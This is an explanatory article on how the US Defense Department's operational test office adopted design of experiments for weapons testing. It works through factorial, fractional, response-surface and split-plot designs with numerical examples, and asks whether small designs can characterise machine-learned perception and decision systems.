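# Design of experiments in US operational testing and its limits for machine-learned systems

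## What is design of experiments, and why did the Pentagon's test office adopt it?

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with planning a set of trials, including which conditions to try, how often, and in what pattern, so that the results show what drives the outcome. Telford's *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments* describes it as a series of tests in which the experimenter deliberately changes a system's inputs and measures the effect on its responses. Agricultural researchers took up such methods about a century ago, and manufacturers followed. The US Department of Defense adopted them as policy only in 2009 and 2010, when its operational test office, formally the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), began to expect them in the test plans for major weapons.

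### What the office approves

Weapon programmes go through two broad kinds of testing, developmental and operational. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes developmental testing as work by contractors and the government that gives feedback on a design before initial production. The government alone conducts operational testing, to establish whether the system works in realistic conditions. *Title 10* of the United States Code defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. For example, a radar passes a developmental test if it meets its specification on an instrumented range with its engineers at the console, but in an operational test an ordinary crew has to find real targets with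 it.

The armed services' own test agencies run the operational tests. Under the United States Code, no operational test of a major programme may begin until the Director has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The Department may not make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production (the small first batches) until the Director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. That report gives the Director's opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress created the post in 1983, according to DOT&E. The post remains in law, but the Secretary ordered staff cuts in May 2025 and the office has since removed its public reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

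So a Director with views on statistics can make them felt: a test agency that ignores them risks having no approved plan.

### The vocabulary

In *Taking the Next Step*, Lillard and Freeman illustrate most of the terms with a system that has to keep a lock on a moving target. Both worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that supports the office. Time of day, target size and target speed all affect whether the system succeeds. Each of these is a factor, a condition that may affect performance. The settings that testers try for a factor, such as day and night, are its levels. The response is the outcome they measure in each run, in this case whether the system held the track for the required time.

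A condition, which statisticians call a cell, is one combination of levels, such as a large target moving fast at night. Three factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The operational envelope is the range of conditions in which forces expect to use the system, and a test can only sample it.

Testers can control only some of the factors that affect a trial's results. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) lists day or night, terrain and tactics among the factors they can set, and changes of weather during the trial and unknown differences between prototypes among those they cannot. If an uncontrolled factor influences the results, the report advises testers to record it and allow for it in the analysis, because otherwise their estimates will be biased.

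### The practice it was meant to replace

Requirements documents typically set a threshold, such as a hit rate of 0.80 for a missile. The simplest way to check a threshold is to test repeatedly under the condition the document names until the estimate is precise enough. This measures performance at only one point in the system's operating envelope.

Changing one factor at a time cannot reveal an interaction, a case in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose the testers of the tracking system start with a small, slow target by day. They then try the same target at night, a large, slow target by day, and a small, fast target by day. These tests vary every factor but cover only four of the eight conditions. They leave out a large, fast target at night, where Lillard and Freeman's system did worst because of an interaction.

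Averaging hides the same failure even when the runs have taken place. The National Research Council's panel examined operational test plans in the 1990s and found that evaluators mostly calculated means and percentages across all environments and compared them with the requirement. Lillard and Freeman show that averaging the tracking data from 168 runs over all large targets, all fast targets, all night runs and so on would suggest a success rate above 0.75 everywhere. A regression model with all three factors shows that performance against large, fast targets at night was extremely low.

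Testing every condition thoroughly would cost too much. The panel discussed how to learn about performance in many scenarios when the budget covers far fewer runs than scenarios, a problem it named after Henry Dubin, technical director of the Army's operational test command. Its answer was to assume that the scenarios have something in common and to fit a statistical model across them.

The National Research Council panel illustrated the gain with an invented missile test. Testers fire one shot at each of four distances (1 to 4 miles), with and without obscurants such as smoke, for a total of eight shots, and measure how far each shot misses. If the analyst assumes nothing, the estimate for each of the eight conditions has the full variance of a single shot, σ². If obscurants add the same amount to the miss at every distance, all eight shots contribute to every estimate, and the variance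 falls to 0.625σ². If the miss also grows linearly with distance, the variance falls to 0.475σ² at the nearest and farthest distances and 0.275σ² in between. In comparable cases, testers could instead fire about half as many shots and keep the original precision. These benefits come entirely from the assumptions, and the panel warned that a wrong model would give biased answers.

A real example, though from developmental testing, is the trials of the SPY-1D naval radar against low-flying targets near coasts. The test approach called for 2,880 test points. Warner, the office's science advisor, reported in her *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) that a designed experiment with a fitted model would have needed a tenth of that. In *Radar Detection Performance Using Design of Experiments*, Cortes and Ahner describe what appears to be the same test without naming the radar. There the 2,880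 points came from 96 conditions with 30 repeats each, which would have taken 96 hours. The testers did not have that much time, so they made 670 runs, which they chose by informal criteria and scored as pass or fail.

Cortes and Ahner reanalysed the old data using detection range instead of pass or fail, and concluded that 16 well-chosen runs, perhaps with a few additions, could have been enough. But when they checked predictions against runs they had held back, the 16-run design's error was nearly three times that of a 64-run design. The one interaction they found with the 16-run design also did not reappear with the larger design, where they found two others. On this evidence, Warner's tenfold saving looks plausible, but the 180-fold saving does not.

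### From agreement to instruction

The panel's 1998 advice to use modern experimental design had no quick effect. On 20 February 2009, at the request of the heads of the service test agencies, the office hosted a meeting with technical staff from those agencies and two specialists from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agreement that followed that year, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation*, committed the agencies to the method "as a discipline to improve the planning, execution, analysis, and reporting" of tests. The signatories noted that the approach would not necessarily reduce the resources an adequate test needs, and that every agency would have to build up a trained group. They expected the method to provide evidence, gathered from the first developmental trials onwards, that a system performs across its operational envelope.

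The agencies agreed on the method in principle, but Warner records that they went on disagreeing about how to apply it. J. Michael Gilmore, who had become Director in 2009, responded on 19 October 2010 with a memorandum, DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments*, which told the agencies what he would look for when a plan came to him for approval. He wanted a stated goal, framed around the whole mission in a realistic environment, and quantitative responses tied to that mission. The plan had to cover the factors that affect those responses, across their levels, and explain how testers would vary them through both developmental and operational trials. He also asked for statistical measures such as power, the probability that a test detects a factor's effect of a stated size if the effect exists, so that decision-makers could weigh extra runs against the certainty they would add.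 He added that he did not want a "cookbook", since each programme would need its own trade-offs.

By 2013 Gilmore thought that the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force was using design of experiments but missing its purpose. On 26 June he sent the agency a memorandum titled *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (DOT&E, 2013). He wrote that most of the Navy's designs aimed only to verify thresholds. He wanted them to characterise performance, which means estimating how it changes across the envelope. Checking a requirement was one part of that goal.

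Two of his cases show the difference. The Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS) is a laser-guided rocket that aircraft fire at ground targets. In its test, every low-altitude run took place at short slant range (the straight-line distance from aircraft to target) and every high-altitude run at long slant range. The results differed between the two groups, but no one could determine from the data whether altitude or distance was the cause. Statisticians call such factors confounded. If the testers had also flown some low runs at long range and some high runs at short range, analysts could have separated the two effects and predicted results for all four combinations. The flights may have been adequate for checking a requirement, but they were close to useless for a pilot choosing between flying lower and flying closer.

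The other case concerned the defence of the LHA-6, an amphibious assault ship, against incoming threats. The draft plan varied whether threats came from one direction or several, but called for recording their angle of arrival rather than setting it. The ship's guns are not arranged symmetrically, so the angle could well change the result, and recording it would not guarantee that the test included dangerous angles. The testers had little reason to leave the angle to chance, because they could have steered the remotely controlled targets to any angle they wanted.

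The Navy agency was reluctant because, as it warned in its manual, extra conditions could make a test grow exponentially. That is true if testers run every combination, but Gilmore replied that other designs avoid this growth by spreading a fixed number of runs over the envelope. He also objected when planners left out conditions that a requirement did not mention. The plan for the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, for example, concentrated on single incoming targets, although the Navy uses the missile against several at once. He allowed exceptions such as body armour, for which a single test against the threshold may be right because the threshold itself must be met.

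A month later Gilmore wrote to all the test agencies. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013) was meant to correct a habit that had spread in the meantime. Testers were calculating a single power figure from the number of runs and treating the plan as adequate if the figure was high. This calculation ignores where in the envelope the runs lie, so a good design and a confounded one of the same size get the same figure. Gilmore also matched kinds of design to test goals. Screening many factors to find the important ones belongs mainly in development, and the usual goal of an operational test is to characterise performance. He cautioned that design of experiments offers no "magical" way to predict performance in untested parts of the envelope.

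### Where learned systems differ

Design of experiments depends on choosing the right factors. Gilmore's 2010 guidance gave that task to expert operators and engineers, and in July 2013 he still put the choice of factors and responses ahead of any statistical measure. For a radar, the experts can use physics. Cortes and Ahner could compare their fitted model with a standard radar equation, which has terms for transmitted power, signal losses and other quantities. There is no comparable equation for a learned system, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules.

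A learned perception model turns sensor data into a judgement about what is there, for example "truck, upper left". The usual kind is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that can have many millions of adjustable parameters. Developers feed it labelled images, measure how wrong its answers are, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this until the answers are good, without anyone writing down what a truck looks like. The input is also very large. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains 1,228,800 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Two images may both count as "night, wooded terrain, two kilometres" but differ in almost every one of those numbers, because the branches, the angle of the vehicle and the mud on its side are different. The network computes its answer from these numbers and does not receive the test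 planner's label for the condition.

A learned decision model produces an action, such as turning left, holding fire or sending an interceptor to a particular target. Developers may fit it to records of what human operators did. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in a simulator, a scoring rule grades the outcome, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Some decision models take only a few dozen numbers, such as positions and speeds. Others take images, and their input grows with time. One minute of video at ten frames a second, at the image size above, is about 737 million numbers. Each action also changes what the model receives next, so the tester sets only the starting point of a run, and the rest depends on the model's actions. The designs that Gilmore asked for describe a run by a few settings, such as light,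 range, terrain and threat. Can a few factors that a tester can control represent these inputs?

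## How does a factorial or response-surface test work?

The method is easiest to follow when a few factors describe the system. Suppose testers want to know from how far away an aircraft's sensor can identify vehicles on the ground. They vary three factors, each with two levels: terrain (open or wooded), light (day or night) and look-down angle (shallow or steep). The response is the identification distance in kilometres.

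Statisticians code the two levels of a factor as −1 and +1 so that they can calculate with them. Let A stand for terrain, B for light and C for angle, with +1 meaning wooded, night and steep. Suppose that the average distance follows the equation

y = 6 − 1.0A − 0.5B + 0.25C − 0.5AB,

where AB is A multiplied by B. Real testers would not know this equation, and the purpose of their test is to recover it. A design that includes every combination of levels is a full factorial. Here it has eight conditions, with these average distances:

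| Terrain (A) | Light (B) | Angle (C) | Average distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (−1) | Day (−1) | Shallow (−1) | 6.75 |
| Open (−1) | Day (−1) | Steep (+1) | 7.25 |
| Open (−1) | Night (+1) | Shallow (−1) | 6.75 |
| Open (−1) | Night (+1) | Steep (+1) | 7.25 |
| Wooded (+1) | Day (−1) | Shallow (−1) | 5.75 |
| Wooded (+1) | Day (−1) | Steep (+1) | 6.25 |
| Wooded (+1) | Night (+1) | Shallow (−1) | 3.75 |
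| Wooded (+1) | Night (+1) | Steep (+1) | 4.25 |

The constant, 6, is the average of all eight results. Each coefficient is half the difference between the average results at a factor's two levels, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units. The sensor therefore averages 7 km in the open and 5 km in woods, and a steep angle adds half a kilometre everywhere.

Going from day to night changes the distance by 2 × (−0.5 − 0.5A) km. The change is zero in the open, where A is −1, and −2 km in woods, where A is +1. In the table, for example, the distance in woods at a shallow angle falls from 5.75 km to 3.75 km. The coefficient for light reflects only the average of the two changes, −1 km. The AB term, called the interaction, accounts for the difference between them.

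A tester who started in the open by day and changed only the light would have concluded that night does no harm. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same mistake in its account of how BMW validated its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The response in the example is the distance at which one of the car's neural-network sensor channels detects another vehicle jutting into the lane. Changing one factor at a time, with 20 repeats of each of five settings, took 100 runs and missed the effect of the other vehicle's orientation, which mattered only at the higher driving speed. A full factorial of four factors, with six repeats of each of its 16 conditions, took 96 runs and found both the effect and its interaction with speed. The data came from a known equation with random noise added, so the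 example shows how the statistics work but not how BMW's sensors behave.

### From noisy runs to coefficients

Real runs scatter around the average for their condition. Analysts allow for this by fitting

y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃C + β₁₂AB + β₁₃AC + β₂₃BC + β₁₂₃ABC + ε,

where the βs are unknown coefficients and ε is noise with standard deviation σ. Regression finds the coefficients that make the squared differences between the equation and the data as small as possible. In a balanced two-level design the calculation is simple. To get the coefficient for light, add up the distances from all the night runs, subtract those from all the day runs, and divide by the total number of runs, N.

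Every run contributes to the estimate of every coefficient, so each coefficient has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of σ/√N. With two runs in each condition, N is 16, and if σ is 1 km the standard error is 0.25 km. The formula does not depend on the number of factors, so testers can add a factor without losing precision on the others if they keep N the same and the design balanced.

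Analysts also have to estimate σ, and pooling the runs helps with this too. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) include an example with 12 runs, three in each of four conditions. An analyst who treats each condition alone has only three values for estimating the scatter, so the confidence intervals are wide. Pooling the scatter from all 12 runs made the intervals 25 to 50 per cent shorter. The estimated averages did not change, because the model had four coefficients for four conditions. Pooling assumes that the scatter is about the same in every condition. If it is not, the pooled intervals are too short for the noisier conditions.

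Dropping terms from the model improves precision further, as in the National Research Council's missile example. In a balanced two-level design with N runs and a model with p coefficients, the variance of the predicted average in each tested condition is σ² × p/N. With 16 runs of the sensor, if an analyst could be sure that only the constant, A, B, C and AB matter, dropping the other three terms would cut this variance from 0.5σ² to 0.31σ².

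### Will the test find the effect?

The power to detect a factor's effect depends on its size, the noise, the number of runs and the risk of a false alarm that testers will accept. At the usual 5 per cent level, analysts declare an effect real if its estimate lies more than about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) from zero. For the sensor, with σ equal to 1 km and treated as known, power works out as follows:

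| Term | True coefficient | Power with 16 runs, 5% level | Power with 16 runs, 20% level | Runs for 80% power, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | −1.0 | 98% | over 99% | 8 |
| Light | −0.5 | 52% | 76% | 32 |
| Terrain × light | −0.5 | 52% | 76% | 32 |
| Angle | +0.25 | 17% | 40% | 126 |

Sixteen runs would almost certainly show that woods shorten the distance, but would have only an even chance of showing that woods shorten it much more at night. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. In practice, power is slightly lower than in the table because analysts have to estimate σ from the same runs.

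DOT&E's examples mostly use 80 per cent confidence, which means accepting a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm for each coefficient in exchange for the higher power shown in the fourth column. The sensor model has seven coefficients besides the constant, so even if no factor had any effect, a test would still produce 1.4 spurious effects on average. That may be acceptable if a missed flaw is much worse than an imaginary one, since testers can check a suspected effect with more runs.

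A power figure also means little without a definition of the effect. DOT&E's training material includes a test of how a helicopter's speed and type of flare affect a missile's miss distance. Two common statistical programs evaluated the same 10-run design at the same nominal signal-to-noise ratio of 1. For the difference between flare types, one gave a power of 57 per cent and the other gave 94.5 per cent. The gap is roughly what would result if the first program defines a ratio of 1 as a difference of one σ between the two levels, and the second defines it as a coefficient of one σ, which makes the levels differ by two σ.

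### Fractional designs and aliasing

A full factorial test doubles in size with each added two-level factor, so seven factors give 128 conditions. Testers can run a chosen fraction of these conditions instead, but then they cannot tell some effects apart.

Suppose that the sensor's testers can afford only four of the eight conditions, and choose those in which C equals A times B. These are open terrain by day at a steep angle (7.25 km), woods by day at a shallow angle (5.75), open terrain by night at a shallow angle (6.75) and woods by night at a steep angle (4.25). Without any noise, their estimate of the coefficient for angle would be

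(7.25 − 5.75 − 6.75 + 4.25) / 4 = −0.25.

The true coefficient for C is +0.25. The testers would conclude that a steep angle subtracts half a kilometre, when it actually adds half a kilometre. In these four runs, the column of −1s and +1s for C is identical to the column for AB, so the calculation gives the sum of the two coefficients, 0.25 − 0.5. Statisticians call such effects aliases of each other. Repeating the four runs a hundred times would make the estimate of this sum more precise, but it would not separate the two effects.

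Running the other four conditions, in which C equals minus AB, would separate the effect of angle from the interaction. The estimate for angle from those four conditions is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The average of −0.25 and 0.75 is the true effect of angle, 0.25, and half the difference between them is the size of the interaction, 0.5.

The resolution of a two-level fractional design, written as a Roman numeral, indicates how bad the aliasing is. It is the number of factors in the shortest product that stays constant across all the runs. In the four-run design A × B × C is always +1, so the resolution is III. DOT&E defined the three common grades in its July 2013 memorandum:

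- At resolution III, some main effects (the effects of single factors) may be indistinguishable from two-factor interactions.
- At resolution IV, main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but some of those interactions may be indistinguishable from each other.
- At resolution V, testers can estimate all main effects and two-factor interactions separately.

A design with four factors in eight runs has resolution IV if the fourth factor is set to the product ABC. A design with five factors in 16 runs has resolution V if the fifth is set to ABCD. Even at resolution V, each main effect is aliased with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction with a three-factor interaction. Planners accept this aliasing because they expect a few simple effects to dominate, an assumption known as sparsity of effects.

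Air Force testers used a quarter fraction when they planned trials of an F-15 software upgrade, according to DOT&E. They considered seven two-level factors that might affect how accurately the aircraft's targeting pod located targets. A full factorial would have needed at least 128 test events, but they planned 38, including some at the centre of the factor ranges. They calculated that this design had a 65 to 70 per cent chance of detecting an effect of one standard deviation and a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of two.

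### Curves and awkward constraints

With two levels per factor, a tester can fit only a straight line between them. Suppose the sensor works best at a medium look-down angle, reaching 6.8 km there and 6 km at both extremes. A tester who measured only the extremes would see no difference and conclude that angle has no effect. The equation y = 6.8 − 0.8C² describes the curve, but the tester needs at least a third level to estimate the squared term.

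Response-surface designs provide the extra levels with relatively few runs. A full second-order model of three factors has ten coefficients: a constant, three linear terms, three two-factor interactions and three squares. Testing every combination of three levels would take 27 runs, while a central composite design takes 15 to 20. It consists of the eight corners of the ordinary factorial, six axial points at which one factor is high or low and the others are in the middle, and one or more runs at the centre. Repeated centre runs also give an estimate of the noise. Each factor has five levels if the axial points lie beyond the corner settings, or three if they lie level with them.

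Squared terms make sense only for factors with a numerical scale. The sensor's testers would have to replace "open or wooded" with something like the percentage of tree cover, and "day or night" with measured brightness. In another of the F-15 trials, the Air Force team checked whether the aircraft displayed the correct engagement zone for a missile, the region from which a shot can reach its target. Target range, relative altitude and target aspect had three levels each, and the team crossed them with two missile versions and two radar tracking modes. Testing every combination would have taken 108 runs, but the team used a central composite design with 64.

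Standard designs assume that every corner is possible, but often some are not. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain in a tunnel. In such cases, planners can specify a model, a list of feasible conditions and a number of runs, and have a computer construct an optimal design. A typical program starts with an arbitrary selection from the list and keeps swapping conditions for others on it as long as the design's score improves.

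The most common score is D-optimality. Let X be a table with one row for each run and one column for each coefficient. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of XᵀX, which makes the joint region of uncertainty around the coefficients as small as possible. I-optimal designs minimise the average variance of predictions over the operational envelope, and G-optimal designs minimise the largest variance. Planners can calculate these scores before testing starts because they depend only on the design and the chosen model.

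The design is optimal only for that model. If the sensor's planners asked for four runs and a model with only main effects, the fraction with C equal to AB would be D-optimal but would still give the wrong sign for angle. Optimal designs can also leave factors partly correlated. Planners measure this with the variance inflation factor, the ratio of a coefficient's variance to what it would be if the factors were uncorrelated. DOT&E advised keeping it below 5, the value at which the standard error is 2.2 times as large as it would be without correlation.

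### Factors that are hard to change

All the calculations so far assume that testers make the runs in random order. If they fired all the short-range shots first, the crew would have improved by the time it came to the long-range ones, and performance at long range would look better than it is. But testers can't randomize terrain this way, because they can't move an aircraft, its crew and the target vehicles between a forest and a desert after every run.

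Split-plot designs, which take their name from farm trials, deal with this by changing the difficult factor rarely and the easy ones often. Suppose that the sensor's testers make four trips, two to woods and two to open country, and on each trip they fly all four combinations of light and angle. This again gives 16 runs. Everything on one trip shares the same weather, crew and vehicles, and suppose that these shift the results of a whole trip up or down by a standard deviation of 0.5 km. The variance of the terrain coefficient is then

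0.5²/4 + 1²/16 = 0.125,

and its standard error is 0.35 km instead of 0.25. The coefficients for light and angle keep the standard error of 0.25, because day and night runs from the same trip share its luck, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The same holds for the interaction between terrain and light.

An analyst who overlooked the trips would also use 0.25 for terrain, and would find a terrain effect that did not exist about 17 per cent of the time instead of 5. With only one trip to each terrain, no analysis could separate the effect of terrain from that of anything else that differed between the two trips. In its guidance note for test plans, *Design of Experiments*, DOT&E therefore asks planners to say when they use split plots or blocks, which are groups of runs made under shared conditions.

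### The price of pass or fail

The obvious way to check a required success rate is to count successes, but each run then yields very little information.

Suppose that the sensor succeeds 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 90 per cent in another. To tell the two apart with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, testers need

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1)]² / 0.1² ≈ 200

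independent trials in each condition. That would be 1,600 runs for all eight. Pooling the conditions helps with the average effect of a single factor, which takes about 200 trials at each level, or 400 in total. Even so, few operational tests come near that number.

Testers need fewer runs if they record the distance instead of only pass or fail. Suppose a success means identifying the target beyond some fixed distance, and the distances follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions. Success rates of 80 and 90 per cent then correspond to averages 0.44σ apart, and detecting that difference takes about 81 runs per condition. The reduction grows as systems improve. Distinguishing 95 from 99 per cent takes about 284 pass/fail trials per condition but only 34 measured distances. These figures assume that the distances still follow the bell curve far out in its tails, where testers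 have the least data to check it.

In his June 2013 memorandum to the Navy, Gilmore wrote that the Department could not afford tests based only on probabilities. Even when the requirement was a probability, DOT&E expected planners to try hard to find a related continuous measure. Its training material suggests time to detection for a chemical agent detector, detection range for a submarine's mine-hunting sonar, and miss distance for a missile.

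DOT&E's appendices include a missile-warning system for aircraft, the Joint and Allied Threat Awareness System. For one phase with 69 test points, planners calculated more than 98 per cent power for main effects on a continuous response, and between 35 and 80 per cent on a pass/fail one. Part of that gap arises because they assumed an effect of one standard deviation for the continuous measure and a quarter of one for pass/fail. A change in the pass rate from 80 to 90 per cent is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation on the pass/fail scale, but the corresponding shift in a continuous measure would be 0.44 standard deviations, not the one they assumed.

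Werling and colleagues kept detection distance continuous for a different reason. A pass mark would have counted a slightly late detection as a total failure, even though the car might still have braked enough to avoid or soften a collision. But when a sensor never detects the obstacle, there is no distance to record, so they model these complete failures separately, with a probability estimated as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). A sensor that missed nothing in 1,000 encounters would get an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,002. Measuring the rate of rare, complete misses therefore still requires a large number of trials.

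### An official example

DOT&E has published an example appendix for test plans, also titled *Design of Experiments*, about a precision-guided weapon with a new infrared seeker. In most runs, an aircraft carries the weapon towards a target without releasing it, and the testers measure the distance between the aim point the seeker chooses and the planned one.

For stationary targets on land, the planners chose four terrains (desert, mountain, urban and coastal) and two levels each of target orientation, contrast and sun elevation. The full factorial has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions, and three runs of each make 96. They calculated that, at 80 per cent confidence, the test would have more than 95 per cent power to detect a one-standard-deviation change from any factor, and more than 85 per cent for two-factor interactions. The plan used another 30 runs, outside this design, to demonstrate jamming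 and other countermeasures, so analysts could not use the 96-run model to estimate how countermeasures interact with terrain.

The 96 runs are less independent than that calculation appears to assume. Aircraft cannot move to a new target area during a flight, so terrain is a hard-to-change factor. The three repeats are consecutive passes against the same target, which the planners chose because extra passes add little cost once the aircraft is there. Each terrain corresponds to only one or two places. The named coastal targets are all in Corpus Christi, and the named mountain targets are all in Independence. Humidity is high at the coastal and urban sites and low at the other two, so analysts could not separate its effect from that of terrain. More passes over one mountain courthouse would measure performance against that courthouse more precisely, but would not show how the seeker performs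 against other buildings in the mountains.

For moving ships, the planners had six factors: sun elevation with five levels, target type and target aspect with four each, and range, location defences and seeker defences with two each. Location defences combined manoeuvring, radio-frequency countermeasures and GPS jamming, so the planners could not tell which of the three caused a difference in the results. Testing every combination would take 640 runs. The planners used a D-optimal design of 80 runs, without repeats. Its power to detect a change of two standard deviations was 99 per cent for the two-level factors, 68 per cent for target type and aspect, and 56 per cent for sun elevation. They accepted the lower figures because earlier test phases would add information.

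The planners intended the design for a model with all main effects and two-factor interactions. With these levels, that model has 80 coefficients: one constant, 13 for main effects and 66 for interactions. An analyst who fitted all of them to 80 runs would reproduce the data exactly and could not estimate the noise. The planners' power figures must therefore come from a smaller model, and analysts could test any effect for significance only after assuming that some interactions are zero.

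## What must be true of a system for a small design to describe it?

The 80-run design for moving ships can work only if many of the 80 coefficients in its model are close to zero. Any test that covers a large envelope with few runs needs assumptions of this kind. To state them, it helps to split the system's input into two parts:

x = g(z, u).

Here z stands for the factors on the planner's list, such as light, terrain and range. Everything else that affects the image goes into u: the camouflage pattern, the mud on the vehicle, the branches in front of it, the electronic noise in the camera. The function g is the physical process that turns the scene into pixels. Let Y be the score of a run, for example 1 for a correct identification and 0 for a miss. Testers set z, take whatever u the range happens to supply, and estimate

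m(z) = E[Y | z],

which is the average score in condition z over that supply of u. A small design describes the system well if four things are true:

- Only a few of the listed factors matter much, and interactions among three or more of them are small.
- The average m(z) changes smoothly, so that testers can infer performance between the points they tested.
- The planner can name the factors that matter, and set them.
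- The variation that comes from u behaves like random noise, and the field supplies u in the same proportions as the test range.

### Few factors and small interactions

In its July 2013 memorandum, DOT&E told the test agencies that second-order models "tend to be adequate" for describing major changes in performance. It cited sparsity of effects, an assumption that fractional designs also rely on. This assumption is strong because a full factorial with seven two-level factors has 128 coefficients, and a second-order model sets to zero the 99 that belong to interactions among three or more factors.

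The memorandum cites a textbook for the principle. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) checked it against 46 published experiments from fields such as chemistry, materials and manufacturing. All were full factorials with two levels per factor, so every interaction could be estimated. Many measured more than one outcome, which gave 113 responses in total. An effect counted as active if it stood out clearly from the many small effects in the same experiment.

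| Kind of effect | Possible | Active | Share active | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% | 37–46% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% | 9–14% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% | 4.5–9.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% | 0.8–7.1% |

Interactions also tended to occur between factors that mattered on their own. A two-factor interaction was active in 33 per cent of cases if both factors had active main effects, but in only 0.5 per cent if neither did. Statisticians call this pattern heredity. Because of it, testers can usually use the main effects to decide which interactions to examine more closely.

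These percentages are rough. The method that identified the active effects estimates the noise from the small effects, so it assumes that most effects are negligible. On the other hand, Li notes that researchers often run a full factorial only after a screening experiment has removed the unimportant factors, which would make every kind of effect look more common than it is.

But many of the two- and three-factor interactions were larger than the median main effect. One experiment measured how seven factors, such as oil viscosity and rotation speed, affected the drag in a disengaged clutch. Seven of its 35 possible three-factor interactions were active, and a second-order model would have left out all of them. The number of active interactions also depends on the scale of measurement. Analysts often take logarithms in the hope of removing interactions, but for the clutch this raised the number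 of active two-factor interactions from 9 to 12.

Li's collection consists of physical products and processes. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) notes that AI researchers do not use design of experiments widely, so a similar survey of learned systems would have few experiments to draw on.

The closest evidence concerns the parts of a single input. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hid random subsets of the words in film reviews given to a classifier, and of the image patches and caption words given to a model that matches pictures with captions. They recorded how each model's output changed and fitted a function with coefficients for the individual parts and their interactions. The inputs had between 60 and 512 parts, so there were at least 2⁶⁰ possible coefficients, yet about 200 of them reproduced the outputs as well as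 the full fit did. The strong interactions also showed heredity. On average, more than 80 per cent of the combinations formed by removing one part from a strong interaction were also among the strongest.

So a learned model can be sparse in some description of its input. But each of these fits applies to one text or one picture, and the next input has different coefficients. Hiding a patch of a picture is also unlike nightfall, which changes every patch at once. And a sparse model can include three-way interactions, which a second-order model has no terms for. In a question-answering example in *SPEX* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method, the most important three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked.

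### Smooth change between tested points

A tester who measures performance at two levels of a factor and draws a straight line between them may be wrong in the middle. The possible error depends on how sharply the true curve bends. If the levels are a distance h apart and the curve's second derivative never exceeds M in size, the error is at most Mh²/8. The sensor that worked best at a medium look-down angle had the curve y = 6.8 − 0.8C². With M = 1.6 and h = 2, the limit is 0.8 km, which is exactly the error at the medium angle. Adding a third level in the middle halves h and reduces the limit to 0.2 km.

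The formula is useful only to someone who has an idea of M. Engineers can get one for a radar from the radar equation, but a neural network has no equivalent. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of the Pentagon's developmental test office (DTE&A), warns that machine-learned systems often respond chaotically to slight changes in input, and that without an underlying theory it is difficult to interpolate between test points or extrapolate beyond them.

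However, the design only needs the average, m(z), to be smooth, and it can be smooth even if individual outputs are not. Suppose a model identifies a vehicle behind one set of branches correctly up to some distance and always fails beyond it, and that this distance differs from scene to scene. If these distances are normally distributed with a mean of 4 km and a standard deviation of 1 km, the average success rate is 84 per cent at 3 km, 50 per cent at 4 km and 16 per cent at 5 km. It never falls by more than about 4 percentage points per 100 metres, so a few test distances are enough to trace it. Even if the output for each scene flipped back and forth several times, the flips would average out as long as they came at different distances in different scenes.

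The office's warning therefore applies more strongly to single outputs than to averages. But averaging does not help if performance drops at the same point in every scene. Suppose the software switches to a second, weaker network whenever the aircraft flies above 3,000 metres. Performance then drops at that altitude in every scene, and the average falls just as abruptly. Without a theory, nobody can rule out such a drop in advance, so testers have to look for it by adding runs between the design points and comparing the results with the fitted model's predictions.

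Even a smooth and accurate average has limited uses. A commander could learn from the curve above that the model will identify about half of the trucks at 4 km, but not which half.

### Factors that nobody listed

The choice of factors determines how much of the variation in the scores a design can explain. According to the law of total variance,

Var(Y) = Var(m(z)) + E[Var(Y | z)].

Var(m(z)) is the variance of the condition averages, which is the most variance that any model of the listed factors can account for. E[Var(Y | z)] is the within-condition variation, the average variance of scores among runs with the same settings of every listed factor.

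A neural network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same pixels. If its scores vary within the condition "night, wooded, two kilometres", the reason is that u varied, not that the network behaved randomly. DOT&E's memorandum distinguishes software tests, in which the outcome is deterministic, from tests of systems with random outcomes. A network can count as either, because its output is deterministic given every pixel but random to someone who knows only the light, the terrain and the range.

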